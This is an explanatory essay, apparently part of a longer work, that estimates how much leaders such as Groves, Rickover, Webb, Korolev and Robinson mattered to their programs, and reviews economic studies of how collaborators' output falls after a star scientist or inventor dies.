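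Groves said that if Nichols died, he could keep the project running, though at great strain to himself. If Groves died, Nichols was quite capable of taking over his position. But Nichols knew less about Groves's responsibilities than Groves knew about his, so Groves did not think Nichols could do both jobs. Stimson told Groves to get a second-in-command immediately and said he could have any officer in the Army, whatever that officer was doing.

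Groves listed about six candidates for deputy. The new deputy would have to rely on Nichols, so Groves asked Nichols to cross out anyone he did not want. Nichols crossed out several, starting with a close friend of Groves's. Groves did not object, though he always suspected that Nichols was testing whether the offer was sincere. Groves thought Farrell was the best of those who remained, and Nichols said Farrell would have been his first choice too.

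In his memoir, Groves lists having no replacements for himself and Nichols as one of his mistakes. He had relied on both of them to stay healthy under great strain and to survive frequent flying.

Stimson was talking about losing Groves after he had spent 27 months in the job, not about never having appointed him. By then Groves knew things about the project that nobody else did, partly because his security rules kept most people from learning about any work but their own. He had also not prepared a successor. Marshall had been more careful about this risk in 1942, when he, Nichols and his chief engineer were the only men in the new district who knew its purpose. The three agreed never to travel on the same plane or train. Groves evidently believed that the Army had several officers good enough to be his deputy, but he doubted that any newcomer could learn enough about the project before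 it ended.

### Oppenheimer and Los Alamos

Groves's choice of Oppenheimer may have been the decision that another general was least likely to make. Oppenheimer had never run a large organization or won a Nobel Prize, and some people said he could not run a hamburger stand. The more obvious candidates were Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Harold Urey, who had all won the prize and were already leading important parts of the research. Moving any of them to Los Alamos would have disrupted work that the project needed just as much.

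A slower director at Los Alamos would not necessarily have delayed the bomb, since the laboratory could not finish one until the factories had made enough fuel. But it had little time to spare on the plutonium bomb. In 1944 its scientists found that their original design, which fired two pieces of plutonium together, would not work. They had about a year to develop implosion, a harder method that uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. A director who let this work slip by three months would have lost all the time that Groves gained at Hanford.

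Los Alamos kept going after Oppenheimer left in October 1945. The physicist Norris Bradbury took over and remained director until 1970. Many scientists returned to their universities, and *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the years from 1947, covers the effort to revitalize the laboratory. In 1948 it tested three new bombs, the largest of them more than twice as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Most of the scientists who left probably did so because the war had ended, and many would have left under Oppenheimer too. Bradbury's success is good evidence that Los Alamos could survive losing Oppenheimer in 1945. But he inherited a working laboratory and a proven design, so his success is little help in judging how Los Alamos would have done without Oppenheimer in 1943.

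### How many months

The evidence suggests that replacing Groves with a capable engineer would have delayed the bomb by perhaps one to five months. One or two of those months come from a later start. Up to three more are a guess based on the Hanford order, and assume that the replacement would have pushed the factories less hard. A poor replacement could have delayed the bomb by a year or more. The Army had chosen badly only three months earlier, when it picked Marshall, and could have done so again.

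A delay of even a few months would have mattered because American forces were planning to invade Japan on November 1, 1945. A bomb that came five months late would not have been ready until January 1946, when the invasion might have been under way or the war might have been over.

Nobody can give an exact figure, in part because separate delays do not simply add up. A bomb needs both fuel and a working design, so

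date of the bomb = the later of (date the fuel is ready, date the design is ready)

Suppose the fuel and the design would both have been ready in July. If a less forceful general delayed the fuel by three months and a less able director delayed the design by two, the bomb would be three months late, not five. If only the director were worse, it would be two months late, so replacing Groves as well would add only one month. The delay from replacing Groves therefore depends on how well everyone else would have done.

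A replacement for Groves would also have hired different people and made different mistakes. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein considers whether the bomb would have come at a different time if Einstein had never been born. He warns that we can't change one variable in the past and then know the outcome. The outcome is especially hard to predict without Groves, because he chose so many of the other people. For example, another general might have sent Lawrence to run Los Alamos. Lawrence's process was the main source of uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and without him at Berkeley that bomb might have been late as well.

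## Programs that lost or changed their leaders: Rickover, Webb, Korolev and the Webb telescope

Groves stayed until the bomb was ready, so we can only guess how the project would have gone under another general. Some other big programs changed leaders partway through, so we can look at what the replacements did. Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program for 33 years, until the government made him retire in 1982. James Webb left NASA nine months before the first Moon landing, and Sergei Korolev, the leading designer of the Soviet space program, died during the race to the Moon. In 2018 NASA brought in a new director, Gregory Robinson, to rescue the Webb telescope, which was years late.

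### Getting the first nuclear submarine built

A submarine of the 1940s ran on batteries when submerged and had to come up for air within hours to recharge them. A nuclear reactor needs no air, which is why the Navy was interested in nuclear submarines even before Rickover had authority to build one. In January 1947 Admiral Chester Nimitz, the chief of naval operations, approved a recommendation to develop them. Hewlett and Duncan found in *Nuclear Navy* (1974) that nobody in a responsible position really opposed the idea, but few officers thought it urgent.

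In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover, then a captain, to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a small group of officers to learn about reactors. In 1947 Admiral Earle Mills, who headed the Bureau of Ships, split the group up and kept Rickover as an assistant with no organization of his own. Two other captains were responsible for nuclear matters and did little to speed them up, so Rickover worked around them. He persuaded engineers at Oak Ridge to switch from a troubled power reactor to one cooled by pressurized water, which the physicist Alvin Weinberg had suggested. He and an aide also drafted letters calling for a nuclear submarine by the mid-1950s, which Nimitz and the secretary of the navy signed.

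The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over American reactor work in 1947, was a bigger obstacle. Its scientists wanted to study several designs before anybody built one. By the spring of 1948 Mills had lost patience and needed an officer to deal with the Commission. Its chairman expected him to choose Admiral Solberg, who knew the agency well and could be forceful without offending anyone. But in June the Navy gave Solberg another post, and in July Mills chose Rickover, although he could guess that Rickover would insult people and embarrass the Navy.

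Solberg is therefore a good guess for who would have led the work without Rickover. He had already argued the Navy's case alongside Mills, so the submarine would probably have gone ahead under him, though he might not have pushed as hard as Rickover did. Less than three weeks after getting the job, Rickover drafted a letter warning the Commission that the Navy would hire contractors itself if the Commission refused to act. By October the electrical company Westinghouse had set up a separate division for the work. The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, put to sea in January 1955.

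Hewlett and Duncan compare this speed with the development of the jet engine. The Nautilus was running six years after development began, while almost seven years passed between the first British test of a jet engine and the first operational American jet fighters. They admit that this comparison is easy to push too far. A closer comparison is with a research reactor that the Commission built in Idaho, a few miles from the land-based prototype of the Nautilus's reactor. Both reactors were cooled by water, but the prototype took four years and the research reactor six, even though the research reactor produced no useful power and didn't have to fit inside a submarine.

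Rickover also spent more. Based on Hewlett and Duncan's figures, his prototype cost about $71 million including research and development, roughly twice as much as the research reactor. The extra spending may explain some of the two-year difference. Administrative delays at the Commission also slowed the research reactor, and Hewlett and Duncan think Rickover avoided such delays by planning carefully.

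A delay of a year or two without Rickover would fit the other evidence. Duncan (1990), in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, writes that Rickover and the Bureau of Ships disagreed mainly about timing, because he thought the technology was ready and senior officers were more cautious. Rickover considered nuclear propulsion inevitable. In the book's foreword, a submarine officer who worked with him from the early days writes that there would certainly be nuclear submarines without Rickover, but the United States might not have been ahead. The Soviets first sailed a submarine under nuclear power in July 1958, three and a half years after the Nautilus. With a longer delay, the Americans would have lost their lead, if the Soviets had moved as fast without the Nautilus to catch up with.

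Rickover's effect on the program's designs is easier to establish, because others faced one of the same choices and decided differently. He insisted that nobody in the program receive more radiation than the civilian limits allowed. The Air Force, which was trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, chose thinner shielding to save weight and accepted higher doses for its crews. In 1957 a chief of the Bureau of Ships proposed thinning the shielding on ships too. Rickover refused, and Duncan thinks the public outcry over a weaker standard could have endangered the whole program.

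Much of this evidence comes from historians whom Rickover helped. He first suggested *Nuclear Navy* to the Commission's history office, opened his files to the historians, and was still running the program when the book came out. But the historians kept control of their conclusions. *Nuclear Navy* credits him with exceptional results but adds that "uniqueness is hard to prove at best".

### Whether Rickover made himself hard to replace

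Some naval officers thought that Rickover had made himself appear indispensable. *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality* (Schratz, 1983), a review of Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen's biography, largely takes this view. Rickover told Congress that the Navy had opposed nuclear power from the beginning, but Polmar and Allen looked for opposition to nuclear submarines and found none. But the officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book recalls that in 1947 his superiors warned him that too much interest in Rickover would hurt his career, because they wanted to put atomic weapons on aircraft carriers first. So the Navy was probably more indifferent than hostile. An indifferent organization can still take years to start a program, and Rickover deserves credit for overcoming that even if he exaggerated the resistance.

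A more serious charge is that Rickover drove out his potential successors. Schratz quotes Admiral Ralph James, who was Rickover's superior for four years and knew of at least four officers who might have done the job as well or better. James said that Rickover pushed out anyone who began to challenge him. Even the admiring foreword to Duncan's book says that he got rid of each possible heir as soon as one appeared.

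A leader who does this becomes harder to replace without getting any better at the job, and may harm the organization. Suppose a program would score 100 under its director, 95 under her best deputy and 80 under an outsider. Her individual effect is 5. If she drives out the deputy, her effect rises to 20, but the program still scores 100 while she stays and would fall to 80 instead of 95 if she left.

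Critics also accuse Rickover of suppressing other kinds of reactor. The second nuclear submarine, the Seawolf, used liquid sodium to cool its reactor, which was expected to allow a more compact design. Rickover abandoned sodium in favor of pressurized water, and according to Schratz, he also blocked work on lighter reactors that other Navy offices had started. Duncan replies that sodium was corrosive and became highly radioactive, that Rickover's engineers studied the alternatives, and that other navies and civilian power companies also chose pressurized water.

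The civilian companies' choice of water-cooled reactors is weaker support for Rickover's judgment if they were partly following him. Hewlett and Duncan believe that these reactors might not have become dominant in America without the success of the Nautilus and of Shippingport, a civilian power station that Rickover also built. Either way, his choice has lasted in the Navy, where every American nuclear warship since the Seawolf has used pressurized water.

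### The handover of 1982

The Navy nearly lost Rickover much earlier. In 1953 it passed him over for promotion to admiral, which would have forced him to retire while the Nautilus was still under construction. The Senate held up the Navy's whole list of new admirals, and the secretary of the navy ordered a special board that promoted him. If he had left then, we would know much more about how far the program depended on him. Instead he stayed until the end of January 1982, when he was 82 and the Navy had well over a hundred nuclear-powered ships.

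John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, announced at the end of 1981 that he would not reappoint Rickover, for what he called "actuarial" reasons. Rickover doubted that others would keep up his standards, and in 1979, according to Duncan, he did not think the naval program would succeed without his constant pressure.

His successor, Admiral Kinnaird McKee, took over on February 1, 1982. On the same day President Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12344 came into force. Its stated purpose, in the text published by the Reagan Library (1982), was to preserve the structure, policies and practices that the program already had. In effect, it gave the office many of the powers and protections that Rickover had won for himself:

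| | Rickover's position | The director's position after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Two-year reappointments from 1964 | Eight years, unless the secretaries of energy and the navy agree to change it |
| Two agencies | Both jobs, obtained by maneuvering | One person must head both parts of the program |
| Rank | Promotions under pressure from Congress | Nomination as full admiral, if a naval officer |
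| Political access | Allies in Congress | Direct access to both secretaries |

The order also requires the director to have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion. It makes the director responsible for reactors from research to disposal, for their safety, and for training, and gives the director a role in choosing the people who run the reactors. Congress later wrote the order into law.

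The program has now run for longer without Rickover than with him. When he left, its reactors had operated for a combined total of more than 2,300 years, and its ships had traveled 49 million miles. By December 2024, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the totals were over 7,600 years and 177 million miles, so about 70 percent of the operating experience came after he left. Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, reports that no American vessel has ever had a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment.

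Williams heads the agency that oversees the program, and his standard is narrow. It excludes the loss of two nuclear submarines and their crews, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, both during Rickover's tenure. Surveys of the wrecks found no radioactivity from the reactor fuel.

A record of no accidents is also a blunt way to compare two leaders. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* reactor-years, a standard rule gives

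highest accident rate compatible with the record ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

at 95 percent confidence. For Rickover's 2,300 reactor-years, this limit is about one accident in 770 reactor-years. For the 5,300 since, it is about one in 1,770. Safety clearly didn't collapse after he left. But if the true risk were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years under Rickover and twice that afterward, the most likely record would still be no accidents in either period.

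The program had several advantages when Rickover left. Its hundred most senior people had been there for an average of fifteen years, and nearly all of the senior men were still there two years later. McKee had passed through Rickover's selection interview, worked in his headquarters and commanded a nuclear submarine. Much of the checking also no longer depended on Rickover himself. By the mid-1960s there were too many ships for his staff to test every crew, so boards of experienced fleet officers took over the job and examined each ship at least once a year. Rickover chose the members and read the results, but the boards could continue as before after he retired.

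NASA still considered Rickover's program a model two decades after he retired. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes an exchange in which the two organizations compared their practices. NASA continued the exchange after losing the space shuttle Columbia and its crew that year.

Rickover's critics said that he had held back new designs. The program has kept improving its reactors, and those in the latest attack submarines should last 33 years without refueling. But neither these improvements nor the program's safety record shows whether a different director would have found something better than pressurized water.

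### James Webb and the Moon landing

James Webb was a lawyer and administrator, not an engineer. He had run the federal budget office under President Harry Truman and then served as under secretary of state. He took over NASA in February 1961, three months before President John F. Kennedy asked the country to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA's spending rose from about $0.7 billion that year to nearly $6 billion in 1966, more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

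NASA's *James E. Webb* gives him much of the credit for this money, which he secured through years of lobbying and deal-making in Washington. But NASA's spending started to fall in 1967, as the Vietnam War and domestic programs took up more of the budget, even though Webb was still in charge and had the same skills and contacts. This suggests that much of NASA's early funding was due to the rivalry with the Soviet Union and the support of two presidents, which another competent administrator would also have had.

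Webb may have mattered most after January 27, 1967, when a fire during a launch pad test killed three astronauts in their Apollo spacecraft. He asked President Lyndon Johnson to let NASA run its own investigation and promised to be truthful about who was to blame, including himself. He then reported the findings to one congressional committee after another and faced harsh questioning at nearly every meeting. According to NASA, his reputation suffered, but the agency kept most of its public support.

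An outside inquiry might have taken longer or turned Congress against the program. But the government had already spent most of the money needed to reach the Moon, so Congress had a strong reason to continue the program no matter who ran NASA. NASA is also inclined to judge its former head favorably. Webb probably saved the program some time and trouble, but it is much less likely that he saved it from cancellation.

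The next large decision came as Webb was leaving. In August 1968 the lunar lander was behind schedule, and George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the second crewed Apollo flight to the Moon without it. Webb, who was at a conference in Vienna, was alarmed by the idea but let preparations continue without a public commitment. His deputy, Thomas Paine, who had joined NASA only that year, was in favor. Webb left on October 7, the first crewed Apollo flight went well later that month, and Paine, now acting administrator, approved the plan in November. Apollo 8 entered orbit around the Moon on December 24. Paine was in charge of NASA when Apollo 11 landed there the following July.

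After Webb left, NASA made a bold decision under a newcomer and met Kennedy's deadline. That doesn't show that Webb was unimportant. He had led NASA for nine-tenths of the time between Kennedy's speech and the landing, and by the time he left, it had the money, the contractors and the Saturn V, a giant rocket that had flown twice.

When a leader leaves, a program loses only what the leader would still have contributed, plus the disruption of the handover, so the loss depends heavily on when the leader leaves. Suppose a director saves a program six months in her first year compared with her likely replacement, three months in her second, one month in each of the next two, and nothing after that. Without her, the program would have taken eleven months longer. If she left after two years, it would lose two months plus the disruption of the handover, and if she left after four, it would lose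 only what the handover disrupted. Paine's success is evidence that the program lost little when Webb left in October 1968, but it would have looked much the same whether Webb had saved the program eleven months in the early 1960s or none.

### Korolev's death

Korolev led the Soviet work that put the first satellite and the first man into space. He died on January 14, 1966, shortly after an operation to remove a tumor. His deputy, Vasilii Mishin, succeeded him, and no Soviet cosmonaut ever reached the Moon. A popular story therefore holds that the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon because Korolev died.

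In *What If Korolev Had Lived?* (2019), Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space program, tests the story one goal at a time. Siddiqi first notes that the surgeon found a tumor as big as two fists, and that even if the operation had gone well, Korolev would probably have lived two or three years at most. Siddiqi then supposes that Korolev returned to work anyway. Korolev had real advantages over Mishin. He could inspire his engineers, overpower opponents, build coalitions among people who disagreed, and get his way with the government and the Communist Party.

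| Goal in January 1966 | What happened | Siddiqi's estimate with Korolev |
|---|---|---|
| More flights of the old Voskhod capsule | None with a crew | One or two in 1966, including a record of about 18 days |
| Docking two of the new Soyuz craft | Soyuz 1 crashed in April 1967, killing its pilot | Probably the same accident |
| Flying a crew around the Moon | Never attempted | Possibly an attempt in December 1968, which would probably have failed |
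| Testing the giant N1 rocket | All four launches failed | Perhaps a first success by the end of 1969 |
| Landing on the Moon | Never attempted | Almost no chance by the end of 1969 |

The Soviets came close to flying the first crew around the Moon. In September 1968 an uncrewed capsule, Zond 5, went around the Moon and came down in the Indian Ocean. A crew would probably have survived. Mishin wanted another test first, and in November Zond 6 lost air pressure on the way home, released its parachute too early and crashed. He did not launch a crew in December, when the Soviets could still have beaten Apollo 8.

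Korolev might have launched the crew. Siddiqi thinks he would have asked the designers of the failed parts to fix them in a few weeks, accepted their assurances and overruled the doubters. But the Proton rocket that would have carried the crew failed on its next launch, in January 1969. Vladimir Chelomei, a rival designer, effectively controlled the factory that built it, so Korolev would have had little chance of finding the fault. His effect on this goal could well have been negative, because two cosmonauts would have been aboard the failing rocket, which Mishin launched without a crew.

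The Moon landing required the N1 rocket, which had 30 engines in its first stage. The Soviets never fired the complete stage on the ground before a flight, so they discovered its faults when rockets failed in flight. Siddiqi thinks that if Korolev had lived, the program would have tested single engines more and perhaps launched the N1 earlier, but still would not have tested the full stage on the ground. Siddiqi blames the Soviet defeat on the lack of this test, a late start in 1964, too little money and political infighting, all of which predate Korolev's death.

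Siddiqi acknowledges that he is speculating about what Korolev would have done had he lived. His method is still better than the popular story because each estimate depends on something that can be argued about, such as who controlled a factory or when a rocket failed. His conclusion about the landing is the firmest, since it doesn't depend on whether Korolev would have taken a particular risk.

However, Korolev may have contributed to the causes that were in place before he died. He was in charge while his engineers designed the N1 and planned its tests. His long quarrel with Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet engine designer, was part of the infighting, and it left him to build the N1 with engines from a less experienced group. Siddiqi gives good reasons to think that losing Korolev in 1966 made little difference to the Moon landing. But Korolev's whole career could still have had a large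 effect on the program, harming its chances of a landing but also giving it the early lead in space.

### Gregory Robinson and the late telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA named after its former administrator, was in trouble for most of its history. In 2002 NASA expected it to cost between $1 billion and $3.5 billion and to launch as early as 2010. A reset in 2011 raised the cost limit to $8 billion and moved the launch to October 2018. In early 2018 the parts were complete, but the launch date was slipping again. NASA asked Robinson, who oversaw the performance of more than a hundred of its science missions, to take over the program. He refused, but NASA asked again, and he started in March.

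In a New York Times profile reprinted in the NZ Herald, Thomas Zurbuchen, NASA's head of science, said the project's schedule efficiency, which compares the pace of work with the plan, had been about 55 percent. It rose to 95 percent within a few months of Robinson's arrival. Zurbuchen found a skilled team that had become wary of raising criticism. He thought Robinson had won their trust, which made managers more willing to share bad news.

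A new leader like Robinson could plausibly make this kind of change, and it happened quickly. But NASA had also set up a board of outside experts, which made 32 recommendations, and the project carried out all of them. For example, teams of experienced engineers went through drawings, specifications and purchase orders to find mistakes that nobody had noticed. Another director would have received the same recommendations. NASA had also changed directors when the project was doing badly, so we would expect some improvement under anyone from regression to the mean.

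A project can raise its efficiency figure by changing the plan. If work takes 20 months and the plan allows 11, the efficiency is 11 ÷ 20, or 55 percent. If managers then allow 19 months for the same work, the figure rises to 95 percent, although nobody is working faster. NASA loosened the telescope's schedule in 2018, and it is not clear whether the two percentages refer to the same plan.

Robinson's record looks worse on other measures, also partly for reasons outside his control. A month after he started, a vibration test shook loose the screws on the cover of the telescope's sunshield. The engineering drawings had not specified how tight the screws should be. By Robinson's account, that failure delayed the project by about ten months. NASA moved the launch to March 2021 and added $800 million to the budget. The pandemic and a problem with the European rocket contributed to further delays.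 The telescope launched on December 25, 2021, and unfolded in space without serious trouble.

Zurbuchen's testimony deserves some weight because he watched the team before and after the change, though he was also judging a director he had appointed. Robinson and the review probably made each other more effective. Auditors find more problems when people feel safe admitting mistakes, and a new director can demand more when outside experts have just listed what is wrong. We can't tell from this case how much of the improvement would have come with the same review and a different director.

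### Starting a program and keeping it going

Robinson took over a project that already had a telescope, a staff and a budget. If he had refused a second time, NASA would have had to find somebody else. But a founder may have no replacement. In 1947 nobody had the job of building a nuclear submarine quickly, so no one would have noticed a gap if Rickover had accepted a routine posting. Without a founder, often nobody does the work until the need becomes more pressing or another enthusiast appears. That delay might have been short for nuclear submarines, which Nimitz and Mills both wanted, but it could be much longer for an idea with only one serious advocate.

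Once a program is running, how much it still needs its founder depends partly on what the founder can pass on. Staff, procedures and equipment stay behind when someone leaves, but personal influence usually does not. Mishin inherited Korolev's design bureau and plans but not his standing in Moscow. McKee lacked Rickover's decades of friendships in Congress, but the executive order gave him a secure term and direct access to the people he needed to persuade. The order may have helped McKee do better than Mishin, but he also had a much easier task, with a proven reactor and a large working fleet, and the program might have done well for years without the order.

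Successors also inherit mistakes. The N1 program had no stand that could test the rocket's whole first stage, and by 1966 building one would have been slow and expensive for Mishin, who was racing to reach the Moon. NASA engineers had insisted on such tests for the Saturn V, and its first stage had passed them long before Paine arrived.

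## What collaborators lose when a star scientist dies

Nobody takes over a dead scientist's place among his collaborators the way Mishin took over Korolev's design bureau soon after Korolev died. The collaborators can no longer send him their drafts, and they lose the benefit his work brought to theirs. Economists have estimated this loss by following the coauthors of scientists who died. The estimates mostly fall between 5 and 20 percent of a coauthor's output, and the loss can last for many years.

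### The coauthors of 112 scientists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, began with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession. Each qualified through unusually large grants, many citations, many patents, a major award or election to the National Academy of Sciences. Between 1979 and 2003, 248 of them died at 67 or younger while still active in research. The economists read the obituaries and excluded 136 scientists whose colleagues could have anticipated the death, leaving 112. The average star in this group died at 57, after publishing 140 papers and receiving about $11 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

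They then found 5,267 of the stars' coauthors on the faculty of American medical schools. At least half had written only one paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper had come out nine years before the star died. The study therefore mostly measures the effect of losing a former collaborator rather than a close partner.

The economists matched 96 percent of these coauthors with someone who had written with a star who did not die. The two had to be at a similar career stage, with similar publication records and similar histories of working with a similarly famous star. The economists then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. They weighted each paper by its journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to the journal's recent articles, so one paper in a leading journal counts as much as several in a minor one.

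Their statistical model produces a coefficient β, which converts to a percentage as follows:

change in output = (e^β − 1) × 100 percent

After a star's death, a coauthor's total output fell by 8.2 percent (β = −0.086). For an average coauthor, that is roughly one paper fewer every two years in a journal with an impact factor of 3. Output of papers written without the star fell by 5.3 percent (β = −0.054), so the loss goes well beyond the joint papers that the star would have helped to write. Both estimates have wide margins of error, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 4 to 13 percent for all papers and about 1 to 10 percent for papers without the star.

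Coauthors' output falls gradually. The decline becomes statistically clear only three or four years after the death, and the yearly estimates, which continue for 15 years, show no recovery. Grief would probably cause a sharp drop that fades. The delay makes more sense if coauthors can work for a few years on the star's last ideas. NIH grants also usually run for three to five years, so some coauthors may not feel the loss until they next apply. As a check, the economists assigned made-up dates of death to the comparison group and found no change in output after those dates.

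### Lost ideas or lost influence

After a star scientist dies, coauthors might publish less because they lose the star's skills, a powerful friend, or the star's ideas. The reason matters for science as a whole. Other scientists get the grants and journal space that the star's friends lose, so total research output may hardly change, but no one gains when the star's ideas are lost.

Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by checking which coauthors lost the most:

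| What coauthors may have lost | Who should then lose more | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The star's skills | Frequent or recent coauthors | Slightly larger losses, within the range of chance |
| Influence over grants | Coauthors of stars with ties to NIH review panels | No clear difference |
| Introductions to other scientists | Coauthors of the best-connected stars | Slightly larger losses, within the range of chance |
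| Ideas | Coauthors who worked on similar topics | A loss of about 17 percent, against 6 percent for others |
| Ideas | Coauthors of the most cited stars | A loss of about 11 percent, against 3 percent for others |

They measured similarity using the subject keywords that the National Library of Medicine attaches to every paper in its database. They calculated the share of a coauthor's keywords that also appeared on the star's papers, leaving out joint papers. The coauthors "on similar topics" are the quarter with the most overlap.

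These results favor lost ideas over lost patronage as the explanation, but not decisively. The differences in the last two rows are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test of influence over grants is also weak, because only about five of the 112 stars had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died. With so few cases, the data could not rule out an extra loss of as much as 8 percent for those stars' coauthors. But the coauthors of the best-funded stars did not clearly lose more than others, which is further evidence against patronage.

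Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether stars helped their friends with journal editors. A star probably has the most influence over journals in his own specialty, so losing this help could also hurt coauthors on similar topics more.

Coauthors had no net loss if they and the star had only ever appeared together in the middle of the author list, which also fits both explanations. In the life sciences, the first author usually did most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory, so two people listed in the middle may barely know each other. These coauthors may never have discussed ideas with the star and probably never received favors either.

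### What the estimate leaves out

The study counts only what the coauthors published, so it leaves out the papers the star would have gone on to write with other people. It also leaves out most trainees. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers appear in the data only if they later joined the faculty of an American medical school, and those who did make up about 8 percent of the coauthors. The economists also dropped former trainees who were less than five years past their degree when the star died, which excludes anyone who lost a supervisor partway through a doctorate.

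The estimate also excludes what coauthors gained while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues write that they can think of no experiment that would measure those benefits.

A loss of 5 percent sounds small, but it affects many people. The average star had 47 coauthors in the data, so the combined loss, not counting joint papers, is about

47 × 0.053 ≈ 2.5

Each death reduced coauthors' combined output by about as much as two or three average coauthors produce, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. The true number of people affected is probably higher, because the data exclude coauthors with ambiguous names and those who worked outside medical schools. But other scientists may make up for some of the loss. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that outsiders publish more in a star's field after the death.

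### Productive scientists and helpful ones

A scientist with many citations may still be of little help to colleagues. *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) measured helpfulness by counting how often authors in *The Journal of Immunology* thanked each immunologist in their acknowledgments. Oettl classed scientists as helpful if they were in the top 20 percent for thanks in any year, and as productive if they had reached the top 5 percent for both citations and papers weighted by journal. In 1995, it took only three mentions to be classed as helpful.

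Oettl studied 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008 and matched each with a similar one who had not died. The two groups together had about 19,000 links to coauthors. The table gives the change in the coauthors' output after a death, weighted by journal and without papers written with the person who died:

| Immunologist who died | Number | Change in coauthors' output |
|---|---|---|
| Productive and helpful | 35 | −20% |
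| Helpful, with average productivity | 28 | −10% |
| Productive, with average helpfulness | 17 | +12% |
| Average on both | 69 | −3%, within the range of chance |

These figures are averages over all the years after a death, so they do not show how long each group's loss lasted. For all 149 together, the fall was 11 percent.

The 12 percent rise is the least certain result. Oettl suggests that coauthors may have had more time for other work after losing a productive but unhelpful colleague. But this group includes only 17 scientists, and when Oettl analyzed all four groups together, their coauthors did not do better than those of average scientists by a statistically significant margin. His margins of error are also probably too narrow, because he treated each pair of scientist and coauthor as independent even though all of a scientist's coauthors experienced the same death. Azoulay and colleagues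 avoided this problem by grouping coauthors by star when they calculated their margins of error.

The deaths of helpful scientists mainly reduced the quality of their coauthors' work. The number of papers the coauthors published fell about as much as it did after the death of an average scientist, but citations to their later papers fell by 22 to 27 percent more. Citations fell by an extra 15 percent when the scientist who died had been thanked in papers for advice and criticism, and by an extra 10 percent when the scientist had supplied materials such as cells or antibodies. Oettl found no clear extra loss when the scientist had given routine technical help. The 15 and 10 percent estimates are too imprecise to rank with confidence, but the pattern is what we would expect if coauthors mainly miss a source of ideas.

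Acknowledgments are an imperfect measure of helpfulness because authors sometimes thank people for their status, and Oettl could not fully separate this from real help. But a list of stars based on citations, grants or prizes would miss the 28 helpful scientists of average productivity, whose coauthors seem to have lost about 10 percent of their output when they died.

### Partners who learned to work together

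Most of the coauthors in these studies were no longer working with the scientist who died, or had worked with him only once. Inventors who share a patent often work together much more closely. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) uses American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Few were stars, and on average they had applied for only two or three patents. The paper compares 14,150 of their surviving co-inventors with 13,350 co-inventors of similar people who had not died.

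Eight years after the death, surviving collaborators earned about $7,000 a year, or 4 percent, less than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15 percent lower. The gap opened gradually, mostly in technologies where inventions take a long time to produce.

Ordinary inventors' partners lost about as much, in percentage terms, as the coauthors of eminent scientists. Their average loss over all the years after the death was about 9 percent, compared with the 8 percent in *Superstar Extinction*. The 15 percent is the loss in the eighth year alone.

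The surviving inventors, though, patented less mostly because they could no longer do joint work with the person who died. If we leave out patents shared with that person, the fall in the survivors' number of patents shrinks from about 9 percent to about 3. This is not surprising, because the average survivor had shared more than half of his or her patents with the dead inventor.

Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to *team-specific capital*, meaning know-how and trust that are worth more inside a particular team than outside it. Two engineers who have worked together for years may know which of them should check a calculation and how seriously to take the other's doubts. If one dies, the other still has general skills but can no longer use what they learned about working with that colleague.

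Survivors of longer partnerships lost more income. The average loss over the whole period was about $3,900 a year, and each extra year between a pair's first and last joint patent applications added about $1,100 to it. If the pairs had simply been well suited from the start, the value of a partnership would not depend on how long it had lasted. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that most of the value comes from experience of working together. Rebuilding that experience with somebody new would take years, which would explain why the losses last.

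The economists also checked whether the death had disrupted the whole workplace. They followed 13,828 inventors who worked for the same employers as the inventors who died but had never shared a patent with them. All of these employers had fewer than 2,000 employees. The coworkers did not lose income, and they produced slightly more patents than expected, perhaps because the death improved their chances of promotion. The economists also did not find a loss among the co-inventors of the dead inventor's co-inventors.

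Surviving collaborators still lost much more when the inventor who died was a star, in the top 2 percent by citations. They showed no clear loss when the inventor who died had earned much less than they had.

### Coauthors in distant specialties

Azoulay and colleagues had too little data to say much about coauthors beyond the quarter whose topics were closest to the star's. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) covers coauthors at all intellectual distances from the star. Si and Wang identified 63 prolific life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and followed 9,263 star-coauthor pairs up to 2013. They measured the distance between two researchers by how much the journals they published in tend to cite the same other journals, with more overlap meaning the researchers are closer.

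The table compares the closest 40 percent and the most distant 15 percent of coauthors with those in between:

| Output after the star's death | Closest coauthors | Most distant coauthors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | −11% | −14% |
| Papers weighted by journal | −18% | No clear difference |
| Papers in the top 15 percent by citations | −11% | No clear difference |

The number of papers by the middle group did not clearly change.

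Si and Wang suggest that a close coauthor loses a source of ideas, which reduces the quality of the work, while a distant coauthor loses an expert in another subject. For example, a cell biologist whose statistician dies may still have good ideas but finish fewer papers. Coauthors in the middle would depend less on the star for either ideas or expertise.

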